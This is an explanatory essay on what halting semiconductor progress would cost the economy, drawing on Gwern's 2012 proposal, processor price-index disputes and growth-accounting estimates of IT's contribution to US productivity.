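# The economic cost of halting semiconductor progress

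## What a halt would stop and what counts as its cost

A halt to semiconductor progress is a proposed policy under which computer chips would stop getting better while factories went on making existing designs. Its supporters see it as a way to limit dangerous AI, since the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computation and better chips make computation cheaper. But phones, cars, medical devices and weather-forecasting computers also use chips, so a halt would affect much more than AI. Estimating its cost requires specifying exactly what stops and what the result is compared with.

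A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, built mostly from microscopic switches called transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Physics doesn't guarantee this trend, but manufacturers have sustained it by moving through successive process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology that each pack transistors more densely than the last. Node names such as "2 nanometres" (2 nm) once gave the size of the chip's smallest feature but are now closer to brand names. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, chips made at the new node run 10–15% faster than those made at a 3 nm predecessor at the same power, or use 25–30%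 less power at the same speed.

Better chips benefit the rest of the economy in several ways. The most obvious is price, since fitting more transistors on each silicon wafer can make computing cheaper, for a bank's servers as much as for a laptop. The same circuit also takes up less space, so a computer can fit inside a watch or a hearing aid. It uses less electricity, which helps a phone's battery last longer and lowers a data centre's bills. Better chips also make new products possible. Nobody in 1990 could have built a smartphone at a price that ordinary people would pay. This last benefit is the hardest to measure, because a product that never appears has no prices or sales figures.

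One phone can stand for all of this. The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced in September, has a 2 nm processor, 256 GB of storage in its cheapest version, a 48-megapixel main camera and a battery that plays video for up to 36 hours. It starts at $1,199 in the United States. Suppose a halt begins now. In 2040 shops still sell this phone, new, to anyone who wants one. They just have nothing better to sell. (Strictly, only the chips would stand still. The lens, the battery and the software could all go on improving, and the example ignores that.)

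### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to *Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It considered two routes to machine intelligence: emulating a human brain in software, and writing an artificial intelligence from scratch. Emulation needs huge computing power, with estimates from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second, while an AI written from scratch might need far less if someone found clever enough algorithms. Slower hardware progress would therefore make it less likely that emulations, which many people considered dangerous, came first. Gwern argued that governments could slow hardware progress by regulating cutting-edge chip factories, because they are few and extremely expensive.

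That goal differs from today's, because Gwern's scheme would have shifted the odds towards AI written from scratch, which is roughly what present-day proposals want to hold back. In a footnote, Gwern credits a writer named Berglas with an earlier proposal for a moratorium on faster computers, modelled on the control of nuclear fuel. Berglas later gave up on the idea as unworkable.

Gwern writes that a slowdown would probably put a floor under the price of processing power, which would hurt low-power uses such as embedded processors (the small chips inside cars, appliances and machines) and supplies to the developing world. Many business arrangements are also based on the expectation that chips will keep improving. Gwern adds, "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills." Gwern says that justifying such a policy would take a very solid case, admits to being unable to make one,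 and goes on to ask only whether a slowdown is feasible. The essay identifies the main costs but does not estimate any of them.

### Four policies that are easy to confuse

"Stopping chips" can mean quite different things, and the phone comes out differently under each.

1. Governments stop improvement in all chips, while existing designs stay in production. This is what "halt" means throughout. The 2040 buyer gets a 2026 phone.
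2. Governments cap the number of chips that factories may make. Phones can keep getting better, but there are fewer of them, and the price rises until enough people give up on buying one.
3. Governments shut factories. The 2040 buyer may find no new phone at all, and has to repair an old one.
4. Governments stop improvement only in AI chips, the processors built for the large parallel calculations of AI. Under this AI-chip freeze the 2040 buyer gets a 2040 phone, though any feature that runs on a remote AI server still depends on 2026 hardware there.

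Gwern distinguishes between ending research and losing factories. If all research ended, manufacturers could still cut some costs on their existing lines, but prices would soon stop falling. If research continued but the factories disappeared, the knowledge would be useless because people would be making chips by hand in small batches. A halt is the first kind of loss, and the 2026 phone could still get somewhat cheaper as factories pay off their equipment and waste less silicon. The cost of the freeze depends on whether anyone can tell AI chips from other chips. Two proposals raise this question: the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, and Plan A.

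### Why a chip shortage is the wrong comparison

The most striking figures for the economic importance of chips don't measure the cost of halting semiconductor progress. Bloomberg Economics (2026), for example, estimated that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. Because that is the cost of a war, it is not a good guide to what chips are worth or what a halt would cost.

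The estimate's method rules this out. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data), and the war takes them off the market. The economists treat chips as a "golden screw", a part without which the production line stops, so output in chip-using industries falls in line with chip supply. Outside China, production drops by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in the other industries that use chips. The model also includes a complete end to US-China trade, disruption at ports across East Asia and a financial panic. Industries that directly use chips account for 5.3% of world value added, so even wiping them out could not take 9.6% off world GDP. The rest of the loss has to come from their suppliers, trade and the financial markets.

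Under a halt, an assembly line in 2040 could still get all the chips it needs, though only of the 2026 type. Estimates of the losses from a chip shortage therefore don't measure the cost of a halt. This includes estimates for the milder case of a blockade of Taiwan. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast that a blockade would reduce world GDP by 5%. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that a blockade could cost chip-using companies as much as $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. The Rhodium figure also overstates the output lost, because revenue includes what companies pay their suppliers.

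The 2021 shortage shows the cost of losing access to existing chips, which a halt would leave in production. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected that year, and the US Department of Commerce cites analysts who put the lost revenue above $210 billion. When the department asked more than 150 companies about the shortage, it found the worst gaps in old technology, specifically microcontrollers at nodes from 40 to 250 nm and analogue chips at nodes as old as 800 nm. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* also reports that buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-find chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to under 5. The main bottleneck was factory capacity. A halt might even ease such shortages if companies with no new node to build spent the money on more capacity, though nothing would oblige them to.

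This also partly eases Gwern's worry about embedded processors. Many of them are already decades behind the frontier. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, calls such older "legacy" chips essential to almost every part of critical infrastructure. Their makers could keep adopting 2026 technology for years after a halt, so I expect the damage there would come late.

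The two kinds of loss also differ in timing. Lost supply hits at once and fades as factories reopen or new ones start up elsewhere, even if that takes decades, as Chatham House warns for Taiwan. The loss from missing improvements starts at zero and grows. In a made-up example where better chips add 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, an economy without them would be about 0.1% smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, and about 1.4% smaller after fourteen. The war estimate is therefore not an upper limit either, because a small yearly loss could in principle overtake it given enough time. But unlike a sudden shortage, a slow loss gives people time to adapt, for instance by writing more efficient software.

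Sometimes lost supply and slower progress occur together. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck a hub with a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives, which are magnetic disks rather than chips but have a similar history of falling prices. Gwern quotes the backup company Backblaze, whose cost per gigabyte jumped because of the lost supply and did not return to its pre-flood level until September 2013. Backblaze's cost also fell more slowly after the floods than before, by 26% in the two years to January 2017 compared with 45% in the two years to January 2011. Gwern reads the episode as evidence that progress is fragile, but the slower decline has other possible causes, including a wave of mergers that left three manufacturers, and the floods may have had little to do with it.

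### Measuring from a baseline

The cost of a halt depends on the baseline, the path that chips and the economy would have followed without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to estimate the cost of its own rules, defines a baseline in its guidelines for economic analysis as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the policy, and warns against using present conditions instead (EPA 2024). Suppose a halt means that someone buying a phone in 2040 gets a 2026 model. Comparing phones before and after the halt would show no loss, but measured against the baseline, the buyer loses the difference between that model and whatever would have been on sale in 2040.

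If a halt had begun in 2012, shops today would still be selling the iPhone 5, which Apple (2012) announced with 16 GB of storage and an 8-megapixel camera. The iPhone 18 Pro, announced fourteen years later, has sixteen times the storage and six times the camera pixels. (The iPhone 5's $199 price is of little use for comparison, because US carriers subsidised phones in exchange for long contracts.) Hardly anyone would have felt the halt as a loss in 2012 or known by 2026 what they were missing.

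Chips may improve more slowly over the next fourteen years than they did over the last fourteen. For its A14 node, due in 2028, TSMC promises about 20% more density than at 2 nm, far short of a doubling. The more slowly chips would have improved anyway, the less a halt would cost, and if they were about to stop improving, it would cost nothing. Gwern cited simple economic models in which funding for Moore's law ran out sometime between 2015 and 2025. TSMC's plans show that improvement has continued past those dates, but its future pace remains uncertain.

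AI, by contrast, could raise the cost. If better chips would have led to much more capable AI, and that AI to much faster growth, then the cost of the halt includes the lost growth. Someone who expects this will estimate a far higher cost than someone who expects the 2030s to look like the 2010s, even if they agree about everything else. Using more than one baseline therefore seems unavoidable, and EPA allows it when no single description of the future is reasonable, as long as analysts don't mix results from different baselines.

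### Output, consumer surplus and transition losses

The cost of a halt is usually measured as lost output, which is GDP on the baseline path minus GDP under the halt. Statisticians try to use quality-adjusted prices, meaning the price of a fixed amount of performance, so a better chip at the same price counts as a price fall and therefore as more real output. A halt would prevent that growth, as well as the extra production from the factories, laboratories and offices that would have used the better chips.

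GDP values goods at what people pay for them, which can be much less than what the goods are worth to the buyer. The difference is consumer surplus. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2,000 for the 2026 phone and gets it for $1,199, a surplus of $801. Without a halt, $1,199 in 2040 would have bought a phone worth $2,600 to the same person, a surplus of $1,401. The halt costs the buyer $600 in surplus, even though they spend the same amount either way. EPA (2024) separates a policy's effect on GDP from its social cost, the value of everything society gives up because of it. The two overlap because real GDP already includes part of the $600, to the extent that the statisticians' quality adjustment captures the better phone. Adding the full $600 to lost output would count that part twice.

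The same reasoning explains Gwern's "price floor". On the baseline path, a buyer in a poor country might get the performance of today's $1,199 phone for $150 in 2040. Under a halt, the price of that phone can fall only as far as factory savings allow, and a buyer with $150 may get a much worse phone or none.

Falling share prices would be the most visible loss and the easiest to misread. Bloomberg Economics values TSMC's ten largest customers at $14 trillion together, and the announcement of a halt could wipe out a good part of that in a day. But share prices reflect expected future profits, so much of the fall would reflect the later loss of output, and adding the two would count the same loss twice. Some of the fall would be a transfer from shareholders to customers. If rivals catch up with a chip designer that can no longer improve its products, its profits fall because its customers pay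 less. EPA warns against counting such transfers as costs. The real transition losses would include half-built factories for a node that will never enter production, engineers out of work while they retrain, and a recession if a market crash makes everyone cut spending at once. These losses could be painful but would be temporary, while the gap between output and the baseline would keep widening for as long as the halt lasted.

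A halt would also free up for other work the engineers, equipment and money now used to develop new nodes. Gwern cites a figure of about $30 billion for the industry's research and development in 2009, about 17% of its revenue. Social cost is the value of what society gives up, so whatever those people and resources produced elsewhere would be subtracted from the cost of the halt.

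## How much better and cheaper chips still get each year

The cost of a halt depends on how fast chips would otherwise improve, and economists disagree about how fast they improved even in the recent past. For desktop computer processors in the early 2010s, estimates of the fall in quality-adjusted prices range from about 3% to 42% a year. Much of the gap comes from differences in how economists measure chip quality.

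### Putting a price on a better chip

In early 2011 Intel, the dominant maker of processors for personal computers, introduced the i3-2100 at a list price of $120. The price was still $120 two years later, when Intel replaced it with the i3-3210, which was slightly faster, used less power and cost $117. Adams and Sawyer (2024) use this pair in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* to show the weakness of a matched-model index, which follows the price of each model while it is on sale. The i3-2100's price never moved, so such an index would record no change, even though buyers got a better chip for less money.

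A hedonic index tries to fix this by estimating what buyers pay for quality. Economists collect the prices of many chips over two periods and fit an equation to them by regression, a statistical method for finding the numbers that best match the data. A simple version is:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second period, 0 in the first) + error

Here b measures how much more chips with higher performance cost. If b is 2, a chip with 1% more performance costs about 2% more. The index depends on d, which gives the change in price between the two periods for chips of equal performance.

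Another pair of chips from Adams and Sawyer shows how this works. Intel launched the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in early 2017 with the i5-7400, also at $182. The chips had the same number of cores (the units that carry out instructions), the same amount of fast on-chip memory and the same power rating, but the newer one ran 11% faster, at 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7. If we treat clock speed as performance and the regression gives b = 1, a chip as fast as the i5-7400 would have cost about $202 in 2015. It cost $182 in 2017, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 10%. With the same chips and prices but b = 2.6, the faster chip would have cost about $239 in 2015, and the fall is 24%.

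### The dispute over processor prices

The official US series, the producer price index for microprocessors, fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007. It then slowed every year until it barely moved in 2012. Taken at face value, this would mean that processors had almost stopped getting better for the money. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, doubted it and pointed to an index from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. (The two weren't fully independent, because the Federal Reserve had built the economists' own new estimates into its index.)

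Intel used to cut the price of an old chip when a better one came out, so even a matched-model price index picked up the improvement. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 or 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have given big customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list price. Or it may have charged the list price, making old chips such bad value that few people would have bought them. Nobody outside Intel can tell which, but either way the list price of a two-year-old chip is a poor guide to what buyers were paying for performance.

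Byrne and colleagues therefore used only the prices from a chip's first year on sale. They measured quality with SPEC scores, which record how quickly a processor completes a standard set of programs. For comparison, they also ran the regression with technical features, such as clock speed and number of cores, instead of the scores.

| Average yearly change in processor prices | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
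|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Byrne and colleagues, using SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Byrne and colleagues, using technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The last two rows are based on the same company's chips and price lists, yet after 2009 one fall is three times as large as the other. Old list prices make less difference than that. When Byrne and colleagues put them back in and kept the SPEC scores, the fall for 2009–13 shrank from 42% to 27%.

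They trust the SPEC scores more than the regression on features because the regression seems to have followed clock speed, which stalled in the mid-2000s when Intel changed how it designed processors. The regression implied that chips did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, while SPEC scores kept rising. They also point out that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, before any adjustment for quality. If the newer chips were also better, the quality-adjusted price must have fallen faster. This seems like a good reason to reject an official figure close to zero, though it doesn't show a decline close to 42%. The 11% also covers only chips with SPEC scores. Chips without them started out much cheaper, and their average launch price fell only from $198 in 2000–04 to $170 in 2010–13.

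Flamm (2018) argues in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the slowdown was real. Flamm's hedonic index, which uses Intel's list prices and adjusts for detailed features including power use, fell by 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, but by only 2.9% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

Flamm also looked for hidden discounts by comparing 1,580 monthly retail prices, covering 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010, with Intel's list prices. If Intel had started discounting older chips after 2006, some of those discounts should have reached shops, and retail prices should have started to fall further below list prices as a chip aged. Retail prices fell relative to list prices by about 0.6% for each month of a chip's age, but no faster after 2006 than before. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Intel sold only about a fifth of its processors in boxes for shops and small computer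 makers, and its contracts with the big computer makers are secret. Byrne and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier version of Flamm's argument.

Flamm also objects to relying on SPEC scores alone, because they leave out things buyers pay for, such as built-in graphics and low power use, and use a fixed mix of tasks even though different buyers run different software. Flamm shows that a handful of features can explain at least 96% of the variation in scores, so an economist who uses those features instead loses almost none of the information in the scores. But that result depends on including a separate term for each generation of Intel's designs, and a plain list of features might miss improvements between generations. Still, Flamm reports that when government economists added other features to a regression like the one Byrne and colleagues prefer, the estimated fall in prices became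 much smaller.

### A simpler check

Measuring how much performance a fixed sum of money buys avoids much of this difficulty. Adams and Sawyer give average scores on PassMark, another benchmark, for Intel processors priced between $200 and $299. The average rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 at the end of 2019, or about 11.5% a year, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 10% a year. Chips priced between $300 and $399 improved at almost the same rate. This check is crude because it ignores graphics and power use, but it needs no regression and extends six years beyond the estimates in the table.

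It also helps to explain the 42%. In the regressions that Byrne and colleagues prefer, b was about 2.6 in most years after 2007, so a chip that was 11% faster at the same price counted as 24% cheaper. That may be right for someone who needs one very fast processor. Someone who can spread the work over several slower ones has little reason to value speed so highly, and for them the chip is probably closer to 10% cheaper.

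The Bureau of Labor Statistics has changed how it calculates the official index since the dispute began. It adopted a hedonic model for desktop processors that combines a benchmark score with selected features, and planned to re-estimate the model every quarter. Byrne (2017), in *Discussion of "A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors"*, called the change of method "highly commendable". The bureau's *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) reports that, starting with the data for January 2024, its estimates for desktop, notebook and server processors are corrected for a statistical bias.

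Adams and Sawyer tried an approximation of the new method on four pairs of consecutive quarters between 2012 and 2017, and found that prices fell 1.1% to 3.9% from one quarter to the next. In the latest pair, in 2017, prices fell 1.7%, equivalent to about 6.5% a year. That probably overstates the yearly rate, because they picked quarters in which many chips entered and left the market, and prices hardly move in other quarters.

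### Transistors, memory and AI chips

Processor prices depend on Intel's pricing as well as its technology. The cost of making a transistor is closer to what a halt would stop. Flamm breaks it down as follows:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a given area of silicon × area per transistor

For decades, each new process node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, partly because factories moved to larger wafers. A new node every three years makes transistors about 21% cheaper each year, and a new node every two years, as in the late 1990s and 2000s, makes them almost 30% cheaper each year.

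Both parts of this have since got worse. The industry expected another move to larger wafers around 2012, but it never came. Intel's cost of processing a given area of wafer rose by 29% between its 22 nm node in 2012 and its 14 nm node in 2014. Intel still reported that its cost per transistor fell by 22% a year between those nodes, but Flamm distrusts the figure because Intel had revised its earlier ones. In 2012 it showed investors falls of around 30% a year for the mid-2000s, but in 2015 it showed falls of 12–18% for the same years. Other companies reported worse results. A marketing director at Samsung, which makes chips for other firms, said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm.

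Scale may explain part of the difference. To print a design on silicon, a manufacturer needs a set of patterned plates called photomasks. In 2001 a set cost at most $700,000, but at 14 nm it cost $10 million to $18 million. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors. A company that needs a few thousand wafers can't, and Flamm describes such companies staying with old nodes because new ones would cost them more. A halt would do them little direct harm, because they had already stopped moving to new nodes.

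TSMC's plans suggest that the slowdown has continued. The company promises a 20% gain in density from its 2 nm node to its A14 node, over about three years. If processing a wafer cost the same at both nodes, transistors would get about 6% cheaper a year. If processing cost 20% more at A14, transistors would not get cheaper. Buyers would still gain from higher speed and lower power use, which cost per transistor doesn't measure.

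The fall in memory chip prices also slowed after 2011. Flamm compares several Korean and Japanese price indexes for DRAM (a computer's working memory) and flash (its storage). These indexes fell by 27–38% a year from 2005 to 2011. From the end of 2011 to the end of 2016, their annual changes ranged from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. Memory prices have risen sharply in 2026, but that reflects a shortage and is weak evidence about the technology.

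AI chips appear to be improving faster. A commonly quoted figure is that the price of AI computation falls by about 30% a year. This is best treated as a rule of thumb, because such figures can mean different things. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the price falls by only 23%. As in the SPEC dispute, the result also depends on how speed is measured, since a chip's peak speed can rise much faster than its speed on customers' actual work.

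### What each rate would mean for a halt

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large differences over time. Suppose a given amount of computing costs $100 in 2026 and, without a halt, its price would fall at a constant rate until 2040.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Price in 2040 | Computing that $100 buys in 2040, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Flamm's processor index, 2010–14 | $65 | 1.5 times |
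| 10% | Performance at a fixed price, 2009–19 | $23 | 4.4 times |
| 30% | Rule of thumb for AI chips | $0.68 | about 150 times |
| 42% | Byrne and colleagues, 2009–13 | $0.05 | about 2,000 times |

Under a halt, the price would stay near $100, except for any savings factories could make on existing designs. If progress would otherwise have continued at 3% a year, buyers in 2040 would miss out on 50% more computing for the same money. At 42% a year, they would miss out on almost all the computing they could otherwise have bought.

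For ordinary processors, 10% a year seems a reasonable central guess, and perhaps a generous one given TSMC's plans. Even if Byrne and colleagues were right that the rate was 42% in 2009–13, that rate would be hard to defend for the 2030s, because Intel was still releasing a new node about every two years in the period they studied. AI chips are the main reason to consider a rate above 10%, so the cost of a halt depends heavily on how much of the computing bought in 2040 would have run on AI chips.

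## How growth accounting measures what computing adds to the economy

Computers are only a small part of what people use to produce things, so a 10% fall in the price of computing makes an economy less than 10% richer. Economists estimate what better computing adds by using growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output among its sources. They credit information technology (IT, meaning computers, software, communications equipment and the chips inside them) with 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year between 1974 and 2012. Rising productivity in chip manufacturing supplied 0.1 to 0.4 points of that.

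### Splitting growth into its sources

An economy can produce more because people work longer, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of the same hours and equipment. Economists can measure the first two. TFP growth is whatever remains:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + TFP growth

The two shares add up to 1. Labour grows when people work more hours, and also when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. Economists capture the second effect, labour composition, by giving more weight to the hours of better-paid groups. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives an equation for output per hour:

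growth of labour productivity = (capital's share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's share × change in labour composition) + TFP growth

The first term on the right is capital deepening. To separate computers from lorries and buildings, economists give each kind of capital its own income share and growth rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has the official split for US private businesses outside farming. Their labour productivity grew by 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2024, with 0.9 points from capital deepening, 0.3 from labour composition and 0.9 from TFP. (Rounding explains the extra 0.1.)

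The equation uses income shares to measure how much each kind of capital adds to output. If companies keep buying computers until one more would only just pay for itself, what computers earn is a fair measure of what they contribute. For example, if computers earn 1% of all income, having 10% more of them should raise output by about 0.1%. This reasoning assumes competitive markets, and it will be wrong wherever companies systematically buy too many computers or too few.

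Economists can't directly observe what a computer earns, so they calculate what it would have to earn to be worth buying. In the figures Byrne and colleagues used for 2004–12, each $100 of computer hardware had to earn about $48 a year: $7 as a return on the money, $31 to cover depreciation and $10 because next year's hardware would be cheaper. Other equipment and buildings had to earn only about $9 per $100. Computer hardware was worth 2.4% of a year's output, but because it had to earn about 48% of its value each year, its share of total income was 1.13%. Hardware per hour worked grew by roughly 11% a year. Multiplying that by the income share gives a contribution of about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour.

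### How a tiny industry can matter

That calculation covers the use of computers. To measure gains from making them, economists break TFP growth down by industry:

TFP growth for the whole economy = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's gross output ÷ total value added) × industry's TFP growth

Gross output is everything an industry sells, and value added is what remains after it pays its suppliers. In an invented economy with $1,000 billion of value added, chipmakers sell $5 billion of chips, equal to 0.5% of that value added. If their TFP grows by 20% a year, they add 0.5% × 20% = 0.10 percentage points to the economy's TFP growth. If all other industries together add 0.40 points, chipmakers account for a fifth of the total. If chipmakers' TFP grew by only 2% a year, they would add 0.01 points.

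The weight uses gross output because a productivity gain applies to everything an industry makes. Suppose the chipmakers spend $2 billion on silicon and chemicals to make $5 billion worth of chips. With a 20% productivity gain, they make 20% more chips from the same workers, machines and materials. The extra chips are worth $1 billion, which is 20% of $5 billion and 0.1% of the economy's value added. Economists call these ratios Domar weights, after Evsey Domar, who proposed them in 1961. They add up to more than 1 because chips count once as the chipmakers' output and again as part of the computers that contain them.

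Measuring an industry's TFP growth usually requires detailed data on what it buys and makes. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) instead estimates it from prices, which are available sooner. If an industry's prices fall while its costs don't, it is probably getting more output from each unit of input.

Byrne and colleagues use the same shortcut, and their figures show how much cheaper chips lowered the price of computers. From 2004 to 2012, chip prices fell by about 26% a year relative to the prices of most other goods and services. Chips made up 22% of the cost of a computer, so cheaper chips alone would have lowered relative computer prices by about 6% a year. Relative computer prices fell by about 15% a year, and the other 9 points count as TFP growth in making computers. Jorgenson (2004), in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, describes the same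 pattern in earlier decades, when computer prices also fell, but more slowly than chip prices.

This shortcut makes the results depend on the disputed chip price indexes. US chip output in those years was worth 0.52% of business value added, and 0.52% × 26% gives the 0.14 points that Byrne and colleagues report for chip manufacturing. If relative chip prices had fallen by only 10% a year, the result would have been about 0.05 points.

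Underestimating the fall in chip prices distorts the results less than it might seem, because Oliner and colleagues first calculate TFP growth for all businesses together and then divide it among industries. The error attributes too little of that growth to chipmakers and too much to their customers, but leaves the total about the same.

Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profit margins. Oliner and colleagues cite evidence that chipmakers' margins fell between 1995 and 2001, alongside faster technical progress. Some of the TFP growth measured in chip manufacturing during the boom was therefore a transfer from chipmakers to their customers.

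### What computing contributed from 1974 to 2012

Byrne and colleagues applied these equations to US businesses outside farming.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Capital deepening from IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making chips | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| TFP growth in making other IT | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
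| Total IT contribution | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

Output per hour doubles in about 45 years if it grows 1.56% a year, and in 23 years if it grows 3.06%. IT accounted for about half of productivity growth in the first two periods and about 40% in the third, although the industries that produce it always made up less than 7% of business output.

In 1987, in the middle of the first period, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. Byrne and colleagues explain that computers then made up too small a share of the capital stock to contribute much, however fast they improved. By the late 1990s companies had many more computers, and chip prices were falling faster than ever.

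The boom was also shorter than the table suggests. Using earlier data, Oliner and colleagues split the period at 2000 and estimated that IT contributed 1.84 percentage points a year in 1995–2000 and 1.12 in 2000–06. Of that, chip manufacturing's contribution fell from 0.45 to 0.23 points.

The right figure for a halt lies between the 0.14 points for chip manufacturing in 2004–12 and the 0.64 for all IT. The chip figure leaves out what companies gained by using computers that better chips had made cheap. The IT figure includes 0.24 points from the production and use of software, which programmers could keep writing during a halt. Removing all software leaves 0.40, but that is probably too low, since some new programs are only worth writing if faster machines can run them.

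### The accounts for 1997–2024

Two US government agencies now publish this kind of accounting every year for 63 industries. The latest edition, described in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026), covers the whole economy, including government. It breaks down growth in total output rather than output per hour worked, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Byrne and colleagues.

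| Percentage points a year | 1997–2024 | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| Computer hardware | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Communications equipment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Software | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| TFP growth, all industries | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| TFP growth in manufacturing | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Makers of computer and electronic products contributed more to TFP growth than any other industry. They supplied 0.169 of the 0.65 points, or about 26%, while producing only about 1.5% of value added. Their output grew even as their workforce shrank. Retail trade, a far larger industry, came second with 0.101 points. The electronics category includes finished computers, communications equipment and instruments as well as chips, so chipmakers contributed only part of the 0.169 points.

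Over the whole period, the use of hardware and communications equipment, which the agencies call IT capital, added another 0.22 points. Together with TFP growth in making electronics, that comes to 0.39 points, or about a sixth of all US growth. Adding the use of software brings it to 0.59 points, or a quarter.

IT capital's contribution declined over the period these averages cover, from 0.24 points a year up to 2021 to 0.10 afterwards. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show the same trend for information processing equipment, which also includes medical instruments and photocopiers. That equipment added 0.5 points a year to labour productivity growth in the 1990s, 0.4 in 2000–07, 0.2 in 2007–19 and 0.1 in 2024. The main reason is that growth in businesses' stock of computers, adjusted for quality, slowed from 28.6% a year in the 1990s to 5.0% in 2024.

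These figures are only tentative evidence that a halt would cost much less now than in 1995. They cover only three years, which followed a pandemic, and they stop in 2024, so they leave out the AI data centres that companies have built since. If statisticians have underestimated recent improvements in hardware, they have also underestimated the growth of the computer stock.

The drop in manufacturing TFP is harder to interpret because the published summary doesn't break down 2021–24 by individual industry. A slowdown in electronics could well explain it, since electronics supplied about three-quarters of manufacturing's contribution over the whole period, but other manufacturers may be responsible.

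Software has moved the other way. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) attribute half of the 2% growth in US productivity to software products and software research. Much of what people think of as progress in computing therefore comes from programmers, and how much of it would continue after a halt depends on how heavily new software relies on new hardware.

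### The claim that chips produced 30% of innovation

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, has published a far more impressive number. In *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, written during a summer fellowship at the association, Parpala (2014) states that the industry accounted for 30.3% of all US economic growth due to innovation from 1960 to 2007. The association has an obvious interest in a large figure, but this one has a respectable source.

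Parpala took it from *Information technology and U.S. productivity growth* by Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2011), an academic study of 70 industries. The numbers appear in their 2010 conference draft of the same research, *New Data on U.S. Productivity Growth by Industry*. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components had TFP growth of 8.86% a year and a Domar weight of about 1%. They contributed 0.099 points a year to a total of 0.332, or 29.8%. Rounding or a small later revision could explain the difference from 30.3%.

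The arithmetic holds up, but "growth due to innovation" is narrower than most readers would expect. Parpala explains in a footnote that "innovation" means TFP growth, which was a small part of all growth in those decades. Total output grew by about 3.4% a year. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute less than 12% of this to innovation in that sense, and most of the rest to what they call replication, meaning more workers and more investment in existing technology. Chips contributed around 3% of all growth. Parpala also reports this share, as 2.9%, and points out that it is about seven times the industry's share of GDP.

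The 30.3% is also a share of a net total, in which some industries' losses offset others' gains. Wholesale trade contributed 0.150 points, retail trade 0.114, semiconductors 0.099 and computers 0.086. Those four add up to 135% of the total because TFP fell in many other industries, including construction, property and banking. The industries whose TFP rose contributed about 0.85 points, and chipmakers account for 12% of that. Both percentages are correct, but the 0.099 points are a much better guide to how much growth was at stake.

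The label can also mislead in the opposite direction. When a bank buys faster computers and uses them to serve more customers, growth accounting records the benefit as capital deepening, which Parpala doesn't count as innovation. The 30.3% therefore leaves out most of what people gained by using better chips.

### What the method misses or misplaces

Production abroad causes the biggest distortion in the US figures. US TFP covers only production in the United States. When TSMC gets more chips from the same factory in Taiwan, the gain counts toward Taiwan's TFP and reaches Americans only as cheaper equipment. Computers, communications equipment and chips made in the United States peaked as a share of business output in 2000. By 2012, that share had fallen by more than 70%, largely because manufacturers had moved production overseas.

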